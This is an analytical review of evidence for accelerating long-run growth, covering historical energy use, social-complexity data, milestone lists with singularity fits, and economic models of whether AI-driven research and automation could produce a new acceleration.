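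Total energy use has grown more like output. Under farming, from 5000 BC to 1800, it doubled about every 700 years. For the years since, Encyclopédie de l'énergie's *World Energy Consumption 1800-2000* gives actual world totals for fuel and electricity, which doubled every 41 years on average. For foragers, Morris guesses that *Homo habilis*, an early human species, used about 1,500 kcal per person a day. Multiplying this by Hanson's population figure of 10,000 two million years ago gives a starting total, which implies a doubling time of about 190,000 years.

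| Measure | Foraging | Farming | Industry | Speed-up to farming | Speed-up to industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, industry since 2000 | 230,000 years | 900 years | 19 years | 250 | 47 |
| Output, industry 1800–2000 | 230,000 years | 900 years | 34 years | 250 | 26 |
| Total energy, industry 1800–2000 | 190,000 years | 700 years | 41 years | 280 | 17 |

Both transitions still appear as accelerations under this measure, but the industrial speed-up is smaller. It would be slightly larger if the farming figure described the whole world. In 1800, world fuel use averaged about 9,300 kcal per person per day, less than a third of Morris's British figure excluding food and animal feed. If that difference had arisen entirely since 5000 BC, energy use under farming would have doubled about every 850 years, and the industrial speed-up would be about 21-fold. Another speed-up of 17- to 21-fold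 would cut the doubling time of output from 19 years to about one year, compared with five months for a 47-fold speed-up.

### What the energy figures rest on

Energy and output figures use the same population guesses, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, and only the per-person figures add new evidence. In this calculation, population growth accounts for 8.6 of the 10.4 doublings in total energy use under foraging, and 7.5 of the 9.7 under farming.

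Some of those estimates are fairly secure. Morris considers his figure for 14,000 BC more reliable than any later one before the eighteenth century, because people needed about 2,000 kcal of food a day to stay alive and the modest remains of their camps limit how much other energy they can have used. He estimated the values between that date and 500 BC from his judgements about houses, tools and monuments. He says he has no firm basis for the rise of 1,000 kcal before 10,800 BC.

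The geoscientist Earl Cook published rougher estimates in 1971, without naming any sources. He put early farmers around 5000 BC at 12,000 kcal instead of Morris's 8,000. With Cook's figure, energy per person doubles every 4,000 years in the five millennia before 5000 BC and every 3,700 years in the five after, so the acceleration within the farming era almost disappears. Morris rejects 12,000 because archaeologists now know that farming developed more slowly than Cook's generation believed, and because growth would then have had to slow afterwards, which he thinks is inconsistent with the archaeological remains. The first reason is strong, but the second relies on an impression of how fast growth was changing, so the acceleration in his figures can't be independent evidence that growth sped up.

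In *Prosperity in the Very Long Run*, Morris (2022) reports that his own research kept producing numbers close to Cook's. But in his account of his method in 2010, he says he used Cook's figures as starting points, which makes the match less impressive.

Morris disagrees most sharply with economists who think living standards barely changed before 1800. Gregory Clark wrote that the average person in 1800 was no better off than the average person of 100,000 BC, and Robert Lucas put incomes in all traditional farming societies between $400 and $800 a year. Morris replies that they overlook Malthus's own distinction between food and manufactured goods. Extra food led to population growth, but better houses, cloth and metal tools accumulated. At Abu Hureyra in Syria, for example, archaeologists found a sturdy mudbrick house from about 8000 BC above the postholes of flimsy huts 4,000 years older.

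If Morris is right, output series that hold income near subsistence miss some of the growth in farming societies and so exaggerate the industrial acceleration. But energy use is an imperfect guide to income. After the Black Death, real wages in western Europe rose steeply, while Morris thinks energy use per person fell slightly.

The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow reject the whole exercise, calling attempts to measure ancient incomes "a bit silly". Morris's general answer to such critics is that numbers are no more objective than descriptions, but an author who uses them has to state each judgement openly. That is a fair defence of publishing the figures, but it doesn't make the uncertain ones more accurate.

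He also argues that his scores are probably within 10 per cent of the truth and certainly within 20, since larger errors would produce absurd results, such as imperial Rome nearly matching Japan in 1900. This test concerns whether East or West was ahead, which is his question, but growth rates are more sensitive to errors in the scores. In one variation, he lowers the Roman figure to 25,500 kcal and raises the figure for 1500 from 27,000 to 29,000. He finds these changes hard to justify and says they leave the basic pattern intact. They don't affect the industrial take-off, but they turn fifteen centuries of slight decline into slow growth.

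### World energy use since 1800

The modern series is much better, though its early part also depends on population figures. Biomass, mainly firewood, supplied 98 per cent of the world's energy in 1800. For regions such as Africa and Latin America, Encyclopédie de l'énergie estimates biomass use by multiplying population by an assumed use per person.

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
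| 1800–1850 | 0.9% | 75 years |
| 1850–1900 | 1.6% | 42 years |
| 1900–1950 | 1.4% | 51 years |
| 1950–1980 | 4.0% | 18 years |
| 1980–2000 | 1.5% | 48 years |

Energy use in the late nineteenth century is a rare documented case of a fast-growing activity taking over from a slow one. From 1860 to 1910, coal use grew by 4 to 5 per cent a year in every decade, and biomass use by less than 1 per cent. Neither growth rate rose, but growth in total energy use increased from 1.2 per cent a year in the 1860s to 2.5 per cent in the 1900s because coal's share rose from 15 to 52 per cent. Hanson supposes that new growth modes emerge in this way.

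Coal use did not keep up that pace, growing by only 1.2 per cent a year between 1913 and 2000. The post-war surge in energy use came mainly from oil and gas. A forecast made in 1910 by extrapolating coal growth alone would have been far too high, while one based on total energy growth would have missed the surge of the 1950s and 1960s.

Growth in energy use has since slowed much more than growth in output. In the 1990s energy use grew by 1.2 per cent a year and output by 3.1 per cent. World energy use per person was slightly lower in 2000 than in 1980, so population growth accounts for all of the increase in total use. Cook's estimate of American energy use in the 1970s and Morris's for 2000 are both 230,000 kcal per person a day, although American incomes kept rising. Economies were producing more from each unit of energy. Energy use is a reasonable stand-in for output during early industrialisation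 but a poor one for recent decades, and its slowdown doesn't show that economic growth was about to stop.

Even modern totals depend on conventions. A coal-fired power station uses far more energy than it delivers as electricity, so statisticians must decide whether to count hydroelectric or nuclear power by the electricity delivered or by the fuel it replaces. Largely for this reason, the World Energy Council's total for 2000 is 16 per cent higher than the Encyclopédie's, although their totals for 1960 almost match. Energy use doubled every 24 years over those four decades by the Council's figures, and every 27 years by the Encyclopédie's. *How primary energy is measured has changed across our charts* (Ritchie and Rosado 2026) reports that the Energy Institute, another major source, has stopped counting by the fuel replaced, so totals from its older and newer editions aren't directly comparable.

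### Jumps and plateaus in social complexity

The Seshat databank describes past societies without relying on energy estimates or world population totals. For *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity*, Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2018) worked with historians and archaeologists to describe 414 societies in 30 regions, century by century, from the beginnings of farming to 1800 or 1900. They recorded 51 variables, such as territory, levels of administration, and whether a society had professional soldiers or written records, and grouped them into nine characteristics. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of characteristics that captures the most variation between societies.

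A single combination of the nine characteristics captured 77 per cent of the variation among societies, with all nine contributing about equally. Larger societies also tended to have more elaborate government, writing and money. The near-equal weights were calculated from the data, whereas Morris had to choose the weights for his social development index.

In many regions, complexity stayed flat or rose slowly for long periods and then jumped. It also fell often, sometimes steeply. *Tempo and Mode in Cultural Macroevolution* (Turchin and Gavrilets, 2021) draws the same conclusion from a review of Seshat results, and *The Punctuated Equilibrium Macropattern of World System Urbanization* (Harper, 2017) finds bursts and pauses in the growth of cities over the past 5,000 years. *The two types of society* (Miranda and Freeman, 2020) sorts 271 past societies by their characteristics and finds two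 clearly separate groups, as we would expect if societies passed quickly through the middle of the range.

Some of the flat stretches may reflect missing evidence. Turchin and colleagues could not fill in 3,700 of about 21,000 entries and used statistical estimates instead. A level line on their charts means only that they have no evidence of change. Some jumps result from conquest. When an empire annexes a simpler neighbour, the neighbour's score jumps to the empire's level, although nothing new has developed.

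Wand and Hoyer (2022), in *The Characteristic Time Scale of Cultural Evolution*, looked for a common pace behind these histories. They lined up 23 regions by the century in which each first crossed a threshold of complexity, and fitted one S-shaped curve to all of them:

complexity = b + a / (1 + e^(−c(t − d)))

Here t is time relative to the crossing, b is the lower plateau, b + a is the upper one, d is the midpoint and c sets the steepness. The climb between plateaus took about 2,500 years, or 4,000 with a looser definition of where the plateaus begin and end. The median for individual regions was 2,100 years. Most regions did not make the climb within one continuous culture, and none made it under one continuous set of institutions.

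The curve resembles neither steady exponential growth nor a hyperbola, but its upper plateau may come partly from the measure. Many Seshat variables record only whether a feature is present, so a society that already has all of those features can't raise its score by improving them. Wand and Hoyer also left out 12 regions that never crossed the threshold, including all those in Oceania and Australia, which makes the rise look more universal than it was.

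Seshat can't provide a doubling time to compare with those for output and energy, because its scale has no natural zero and "twice as complex" has no clear meaning. It also stops too early to cover most of industrialisation. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* counts eight quantitative works on the evolution of social complexity, but six of them draw on Seshat and so aren't separate confirmations. The Seshat studies are most useful for the farming era, where they suggest that growth within regions, though not necessarily in world totals, was far less steady than a constant doubling time implies.

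## Lists of milestones from cosmic, biological and cultural history

Some writers trace the acceleration back to the origin of life, or even of the universe. Gross world product doesn't apply to periods before humans, so these writers list major events and measure the time between them. The gaps usually shrink, and some authors extrapolate to a date at which they would reach zero.

François Meyer may have been the first to do this, according to Roodman. In 1947 he proposed a law of accelerating evolution, and for human history he relied on four upswings, in 4500 BC, 550 BC, AD 1100 and AD 1750. The gaps are about 3,950, 1,650 and 650 years, so each is about 40 per cent as long as the one before. If that pattern continued, the next upswing would have come in the 2010s, and infinitely many more would follow before about 2190. Roodman dismisses Meyer's explanation, which drew on Heisenberg's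 uncertainty principle, as pseudoscience.

### From a list to a singularity

To turn gaps into a rate, an author divides one by the length of the gap, so events 50 years apart amount to 0.02 a year. If each gap is half as long as the last, the time left until the gaps vanish is always twice the current gap, as with the halving doubling times of hyperbolic growth. The rate is then

events per year = 2 / (years left)

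which is a hyperbola.

The physicist Theodore Modis compiled the best-known list. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he collected 302 dates from 13 sources, including Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, a Nobel laureate and himself, and grouped them into 28 milestones. These run from the Big Bang to the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which he dated to 1995. The inventor Ray Kurzweil charted these milestones in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The Russian physicist Alexander Panov separately listed 20 revolutions, from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991.

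In *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, an updated version of a 2018 article, Korotayev (2025) fitted a curve to each list. R² is the share of the variation that the curve accounts for.

| List | Milestones per year in year t | Singularity | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modis, as used by Kurzweil | 2.054 / (2029 − t)^1.003 | 2029 | 0.9989 |
| Panov | 1.886 / (2027 − t)^1.01 | 2027 | 0.9991 |

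Korotayev seriously doubted how Modis and Panov chose and dated their events. He changed his mind because the two lists, which shared no sources and differed a good deal, gave almost the same equation. That equation also closely resembles the 1960 doomsday equation for population. He points out that Kurzweil was wrong to call the pattern exponential, since an exponential curve fits the same dates badly, with an R² of 0.28.

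Korotayev reads the date of around 2029 as a sign that acceleration is giving way to a slowdown, as it did for population, and does not expect progress to explode then. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, also describes cosmic evolution as slowing down rather than speeding up for its first few billion years.

The fits are less impressive than they look. The rates in Modis's list rise more than a hundred-million-fold, so R² would still be about 0.98 if every rate differed from the curve's prediction by a factor of two, half of them too high and half too low. The two sides of the equation also overlap, because the years left at any milestone include the gap from which Korotayev calculates the rate. In Modis's list that gap always makes up between a third and three-quarters of the years left.

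Modis's method also helps to produce the pattern. He sorted his dates into intervals that widen geometrically into the past, choosing the widths so that each interval contained one cluster of events. Panov did not do this, but several of his revolutions are the boundaries of geological eras and periods, which geologists also tend to draw closer together in more recent times. Lists with entirely different sources can therefore still share conventions of this kind.

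As with the charts of output, the choice of end date matters only for the last few events, so the billions of years of evolution on these lists can't help decide between 2029 and 2079.

### Why almost any list accelerates

People know the recent past in finer detail than the distant past, and this alone can make a steady history look as if it accelerated. Suppose an important event happened every 100 years for 25,600 years, but an author divides that time into periods that get shorter towards the present and lists only the earliest event in each.

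| Period, years ago | Events that happened | Event listed, years ago | Years to the next listed event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,900–25,600 | 128 | 25,600 | 12,800 |
| 6,500–12,800 | 64 | 12,800 | 6,400 |
| 3,300–6,400 | 32 | 6,400 | 3,200 |
| 1,700–3,200 | 16 | 3,200 | 1,600 |
| 900–1,600 | 8 | 1,600 | 800 |
| 500–800 | 4 | 800 | 400 |
| 300–400 | 2 | 400 | 200 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 100 |

The listed events exactly fit the formula of 2 divided by the years left if the singularity falls on the day the author writes the list. An author who did the same in the year 1000 would have found a singularity in 1000. The number 2 comes from halving the periods. A different rule would change the constant but still give a hyperbola. *Exploration of Historical Transitions with Simple Analogies and Empirical Event Rates* (LePoire, 2019), for example, dates six transitions to about 15,000, 5,000, 1,500, 500,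 150 and 50 years ago. Each date is about a third as far back as the one before, so the series converges on the present.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber made such a list, with intervals that halve and converge around 2040. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, he also imagines a historian in 1525 who notes that printing reached Europe around 1444, Columbus crossed the Atlantic 48 years later, and the Reformation began 24 years after that. This historian could have predicted that history would converge around 1540. In *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007), Schmidhuber suggests that people and history books may give equal space to periods that get exponentially longer the further back they lie.

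Modis's list shows the same loss of detail. One milestone combines the Cambrian explosion (a burst of new life forms over 500 million years ago) with the first land plants, insects and reptiles, events that Sagan's calendar spreads over about 240 million years. But the list counts the transistor and the Internet, 45 years apart, as separate milestones.

Modis wrote in 2012 that fading memory "would suffice to explain the exponential pattern" of his milestones. But in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) replies that people are unlikely to forget the most important events. He adds that his fit depends mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for any such event to have been forgotten. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about forgetting, but it doesn't address the lumping together of older events. It also implies that the fit is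 little evidence about anything before the Renaissance.

### The peak that Modis predicted

Modis thought the acceleration would eventually end. In 2002 he assumed that all his milestones were equally important, and defined importance as the complexity a milestone adds multiplied by the time until the next one. The complexity added is therefore inversely proportional to that time. He fitted an exponential and a bell curve to these values. The bell curve fitted somewhat better, and it implied that change was fastest around 1990.

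After the 1995 milestone, the exponential curve predicted new ones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, while the bell curve predicted none until 2033. Modis (2020) noted that none of those three had appeared. Modis (2012) pointed out that the exponential also implied more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century, which has three on his list. AI advanced quickly in 2025, but not on that scale.

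The bell curve's predictions were better, but still not good. Modis now counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone, ten years earlier than the curve predicted. In 2002 he expected milestones to become less frequent, but the Internet and AI are 28 years apart, compared with 45 years for the transistor and the Internet. He has since refitted the curve to 14 milestones in human history, beginning with fire, which moves the peak from 1990 to roughly the present and puts the next milestone around 2050. He can't calculate how much complexity AI added until that milestone arrives, so the evidence for a peak is a slight bend in the last few points.

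The result also depends on what Modis chooses to count. Someone told him that he should have included Facebook, but he doubted that its importance would last. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) lists AI, big data and social media as a single milestone. If he had counted social media separately and dated it to 2008, the exponential's first forecast would have come true.

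Even if a predicted date were correct, we would not know what to expect. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024) matches the bell curve's dates of 2033 and 2078 to two future milestones that the biochemist Paul Boyer had proposed without dates. In the first, humans devastate other species and the environment, and in the second, humans disappear. The paper also suggests more positive events for the same two years.

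### Fossil diversity and brain size

Acceleration in biology can also be measured without choosing events. In *Mathematical Modeling of Biological and Social Evolutionary Macrotrends*, Grinin, Markov and Korotayev (2014) found that a hyperbola fits counts of fossil species and genera (groups of closely related species) over the past 542 million years better than an exponential does.

| Fossils counted | R² of hyperbola | R² of exponential | Singularity, millions of years from now |
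|---|---|---|---|
| Marine genera | 0.85 | 0.46 | 37 |
| Marine species | 0.91 | 0.51 | 35 |
| Land genera | 0.94 | 0.86 | 29 |
| All genera | 0.95 | 0.67 | 30 |

They propose a feedback like the one between population and ideas. More genera make ecological communities more complex and stable, so fewer genera die out and diversity grows faster. New species may also create niches for others. As evidence, they report that later genera tended to last longer. But diversity grew slowly in the first of the three eras since the Cambrian began, moderately in the second and fast in the third, a pattern that could as easily reflect separate steps as a smooth curve.

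Fossil counts may also have a recency bias, because younger rocks are generally easier to find and sample. Grinin and colleagues acknowledge an argument that sampling biases produced the apparent rise in the number of species per community, but they side with later work which found that the biases largely cancel out and that the true rise was probably larger than the apparent one.

Even if the hyperbola is real, it is not evidence of rapid change this century. On the fitted curve, the number of genera would take another 15 million years to double and about 30 million to reach the singularity. If fossil diversity and human history were parts of one acceleration, as the milestone lists suggest, their singularities should not be 30 million years apart.

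The largest animal brains, which Hanson treats as an earlier growth mode, instead doubled in size at a steady rate, roughly every 34 million years. A feedback that sped up evolution in general should have shortened this doubling time. The series also includes only the largest brain at each date, so it provides little evidence about how fast most animals changed.

### Observers and hard steps

The biological milestones on these lists are also subject to a selection effect. Nobody could compile a list on a planet where evolution stalled at bacteria, so observers will always find that every step needed to produce them happened in time, however unlikely it was. A long run of past successes is therefore weak evidence that the next step is likely or near.

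In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter drew the stronger conclusion that intelligence probably takes far longer to evolve, in most cases, than a star lasts. Evolution took about four billion years to produce humans, a large part of the Sun's lifetime, and he saw no reason why the two timescales should be so similar. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, it should have appeared early in the Earth's history. If it usually takes much longer, it almost never appears, but where it does, it will probably appear late. This second explanation implies that evolution had to pass one or more very improbable "hard steps".

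Hard steps would not produce shrinking gaps. Suppose n of them must happen in order while a planet is habitable, and each has a tiny, constant chance of happening in any year. On the rare planets where all of them happen in time, the average gap is

T / (n + 1)

where T is the length of the habitable period. With four hard steps and five billion years, the gaps average a billion years each. They would be the same whether a step typically took a hundred billion years or a hundred trillion. Anyone who accepts Carter's model must therefore explain the shrinking gaps in some other way, such as by easier steps or by the way people make lists.

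In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024), Daniel Mills and colleagues question the model's assumption that life evolved independently of changes in the Sun and the environment. If each step had to wait for the right conditions, such as enough oxygen in the air, then humans could have appeared late without being improbable. They conclude that the evolution of something like humans was more predictable than the model implies, though they don't claim that *Homo sapiens* was inevitable. On their account, the long gaps between early milestones may reflect how slowly the planet changed, and that would give no reason to extrapolate the gaps into an age of computers.

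Milestone lists add very little to the evidence from economic output. Nineteen of Modis's 28 milestones came before farming, and most of those came before humans existed. The other nine include farming and the Industrial Revolution, which the output series already cover, and events such as the invention of zero, whose effect on growth nobody has measured.

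## Whether AI has the mechanisms that drove earlier accelerations

Farming and industry are useful precedents for AI only if AI would speed up growth in a similar way. In those transitions, extra output supported more people, who had more ideas, and those ideas raised output enough to keep the process going. The new kind of production could also outgrow the old one and eventually spread across most of the world.

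| Mechanism | Farming | Industry | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output supports more researchers | Yes, through population | Yes, until birth rates fell | Partly, since people still direct most research |
| Ideas raise output enough to speed up growth | Probably | At first, but frontier growth has been steady since 1870 | Unknown |
| New production can replace the old | Mostly | Partly, since farming and industry helped each other | For some tasks |
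| Spread | Over 3,000 years across Europe | About 150 years to every inhabited continent | About a quarter of American businesses so far |

### Machines in place of people

Extra output stopped producing more inventors when richer parents began to have fewer children. If machines can do research, extra output can pay for more machines, as it once fed more people, which would restore the feedback between output and ideas. Growiec and Prettner (2026) point out in *The Economics of p(doom)* that a society can keep adding computing power per person but can't add human brains per person.

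Suppose machines do all the research. If R is the number of machine researchers and A is technology, the idea production function becomes

growth rate of A = g × R^ψ × A^(−β)

As before, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and ψ measures how much extra researchers add. If society spends a fixed share of its output on machine researchers, R rises in proportion to output.

Output depends on technology, on inputs that grow with output, such as machines, and on inputs that don't, such as land. People now belong with land, because their numbers no longer rise with income. If the inputs that grow with output earn a share s of income, a 1 per cent improvement in technology eventually raises output by about 1/(1−s) per cent. Replacing R with output then gives

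growth rate of A = constant × A^(ψ/(1−s) − β)

Growth accelerates if ψ/(1−s) is greater than β. Kremer's Malthusian economy has the same condition, except that people are the input that grows with output.

The table gives the highest β at which growth would still accelerate if ψ is 1. The 42 per cent is capital's share of income in American private business in 2023, from Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026).

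| Economy | Share earned by inputs that grow with output | Growth accelerates if β is below |
|---|---|---|
| Farming, with people as researchers | 67% | 3 |
| Today's economy, with machine researchers | 42% | 1.7 |
| The same, with machines also doing half of people's other work | 71% | 3.4 |
| Machines do everything, and land earns a tenth | 90% | 10 |

Bloom and colleagues' published estimate of β for the whole American economy is 3.1, down from 3.4 in their working paper. At 3.1, automating research alone could raise growth for a time but would not make it accelerate indefinitely. For that, machines would also have to take over a little under half of the other work people do. The calculation leaves out the falling price of computing, which would make acceleration easier.

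AI software could create a second, faster loop. Ord describes a model in which more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. If A is now the efficiency of the software and C is computing power, then R = C × A. With C constant, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(ψ−β), so growth accelerates if ψ is greater than β. When ψ is 1, growth accelerates if the research needed for each further 1 per cent gain increases by less than a factor of two each time efficiency doubles.

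The software loop doesn't have to wait for the rest of the economy to grow. It also avoids the roughly twenty years a child takes to become a researcher, because a copy of a trained model can start work at once. But a better model still takes time to develop and train, so Ord's point about minimum cycle times applies here too. He adds that the model of this loop covers only efficiency, so it may understate what AI could do by also becoming more intelligent.

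*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, treats a runaway loop of automated research as plausible. It cites research on growth models like these as the basis for this view, so it isn't independent evidence that the loop would work.

### Evidence that AI can produce ideas

The clearest evidence comes from mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. In November, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic used the company's internal models to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

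These ideas are also cheap to produce. In October, OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates very roughly that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If each failed attempt cost as much, the total per success was between $1,000 and $11,000, still far less than a mathematician's yearly salary.

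The effect on economic growth is much less clear. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, though he is confident that mathematicians who understood them would eventually find uses. Mathematics is also unusually well suited to AI, because a computer can check a proof without anyone building or testing anything.

AI has done worse at inventing methods for AI research, which the software loop would require. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment for the research group Epoch AI that tested whether models could find a training technique as good as one from a recent paper the models had not seen. In the paper's technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of that technique's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, even though their experiments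 used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the technique and still did not fully match it.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two questions from unpublished research. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. The sample is small, with one technique and two questions. Scores can also depend heavily on the test software. Mint Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on one set of puzzles rose from 13 to 38 per cent after testers changed how the software stored the model's earlier reasoning and actions.

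AI seems to speed up research that people direct. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's research for eleven weeks. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) puts the company's recent progress on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier pace. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the increase, in which case progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times the earlier pace.

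The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

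METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors, less than a year away. But a single doubling of the pace doesn't show that returns are high enough for the pace to keep rising. Later measurements may not settle this either, because Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that AI's R&D abilities are getting harder to measure.

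The results from Epoch and METR are compatible if AI speeds up coding and experiments while people still supply many of the new ideas. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June that no AI system had yet designed its successor without human help. As long as that remains true, the supply of human researchers limits the feedback.

### Weak links

Charles Jones argues that even very capable AI would raise output slowly, because production requires many different tasks and the ones that improve least, which he calls weak links, limit output. In an interview published by McDowell (2026), he imagines a chain with 20 links, where making 17 infinitely strong doesn't help if the other three can still break. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* applies the idea to computers. People have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive,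 because they must still decide which calculations to run.

Jones and Tonetti calculate how much output would rise if some tasks became free:

new output / old output = (1/(1−f))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here f is the share of spending that now goes to those tasks. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is 1 or more, free tasks can replace all the others and output has no limit, but if σ is below 1, every task is essential.

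If AI made free all the tasks that now take 95 per cent of spending, 1/(1−f) would be 20. With σ at 0.2, output would rise to 20^0.25, or 2.1, times its old level. That is slightly more than the doubling in American income per person that ordinary growth produces about every 35 years. The table shows how much the result depends on σ, for which Jones and Tonetti use 0.3.

| Share of spending on tasks that become free | Output if σ = 0.2 | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.5 |
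|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (about the share of software) | 1.005 times | 1.009 times | 1.02 times |
| 50% | 1.19 times | 1.35 times | 2 times |
| 95% | 2.1 times | 3.6 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 3.2 times | 7.2 times | 100 times |

Conversable Economist quotes Jones's published article as finding a 19 per cent gain if AI replaces all cognitive labour and half of the economy's inputs. This figure matches the second row with σ at 0.2.

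These gains are small partly because the formula holds everything else fixed, including the output of the remaining tasks. In the 95 per cent example, workers and equipment would no longer be needed for most of what they do now. If all of them could move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, output would rise about 42-fold instead of 2.1-fold. A whole workforce couldn't retrain that fully in a few years, but many people would change jobs over several decades. The formula is therefore a better guide to AI's first effects than to its long-run ones.

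In Jones and Tonetti's full simulation, workers can move between tasks and automation also speeds up research. If machines keep improving as they have across American business, growth accelerates so slowly that income per person in 2060 is only 13 per cent higher than it would be at a constant growth rate. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. This second simulation starts with growth of 4.2 per cent a year, about twice the actual rate, so its dates are probably too early even if its assumptions about machines are right.

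Their model has its own condition on returns, under which growth explodes if a combined measure of the feedback exceeds 1. This measure is 0.95 in the first simulation and 2.06 in the second. A fairly small change in the assumptions could therefore push the first simulation over the threshold, though the acceleration would still be slow.

The historical evidence behind the simulations is weaker than the algebra. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost at least 87 per cent of later productivity growth. That supports the idea that growth depends on automating more tasks, not just on improving machines for tasks they already do. But Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines performed in each period. If the true rate of automation was half as high as estimated, their figure for how much faster machines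 improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

Critics mostly dispute how soon AI will remove the weak links. Bayesian Investor (2026) expects automation to come earlier than Jones assumes, and therefore expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040. Coey (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to how seriously they take bottlenecks. In an older model by Aghion, Jones and Jones, bottlenecks can hold growth back, but growth can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

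Tests on ordinary office work suggest that many weak links remain. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded AI on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, and the two leading models averaged 65 per cent. In Epoch's November update, a newer model averaged 82 per cent, but none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. A person still has to find and fix what is wrong, which may take much of the time the AI saved.

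### Whether computing replaces other inputs

Earlier transitions differed in how far the new kind of production replaced the old. Hanson's fit suggests that farming mostly displaced foraging, while industry and farming made each other more useful. The exponent in his formula was 2.4 for farming and 0.094 for industry. Jones and Tonetti use a formula of the same form, and their elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3 corresponds to an exponent of about −2.3. If the old mode stops growing, a new one can still raise total output without limit when the exponent is positive, but not when it is negative. If Jones and Tonetti are right about σ, AI that automates only some tasks is therefore unlike both farming and industry.

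Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for signs that computing was replacing other inputs. When something gets cheaper, its share of spending rises if people buy enough more of it in place of other things, and falls if it mainly complements them. For example, if the price of computing halves and firms use only 50 per cent more of it, they spend a quarter less on it. Nordhaus applied this reasoning to consumer spending and production, and his tests suggested that a singularity was not near.

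Jones and Tonetti provide a more recent version of the test. The share of American business income that went to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent during the internet boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 per cent. Computing power grew enormously over the same period, so this pattern in the share is good evidence that ordinary computers mainly complemented other inputs.

The falling share for computers is weaker evidence about AI. The figures come from statistics published in 2024, before much of the recent investment in AI. Growiec and Prettner also argue that machines will switch from complementing people to replacing them once they can do every essential task. The computers in these figures still need people to direct them, so their falling share can't rule out such a switch. If it happens, Growiec and Prettner expect output growth to rise towards the rate at which computing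 power accumulates, historically 20 to 30 per cent a year. Output would then double about every three or four years, five to seven times as fast as it has recently. This acceleration would still be much smaller than the one Hanson forecasts.

### How fast AI can spread

Early farmers had to move and clear land, and industrialising countries had to build factories, but once a company has trained an AI model, it can run copies on any suitable chips it has. This is the clearest reason AI could spread faster than earlier growth modes did.

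Businesses take longer to change how they work. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), although the share is above 60 per cent among computing and publishing firms. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 per cent of companies said AI had affected their operating profit, no more than before. Electricity spread slowly through factories for similar reasons. The economic historian Paul David called the electric factory "a long-delayed and far from automatic business" (quoted in Rinehart's 2026 testimony to the US Senate).

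The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, quoted in Slashdot's *Where's The Evidence That AI Increases Productivity?*, estimates that American productivity rose by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4 per cent a year over the previous decade. He sees this as evidence that AI has begun to affect the economy. One year of faster growth may be an early sign of such an effect, but it is not enough to establish one, especially since the faster growth of 1996 to 2004 did not last.

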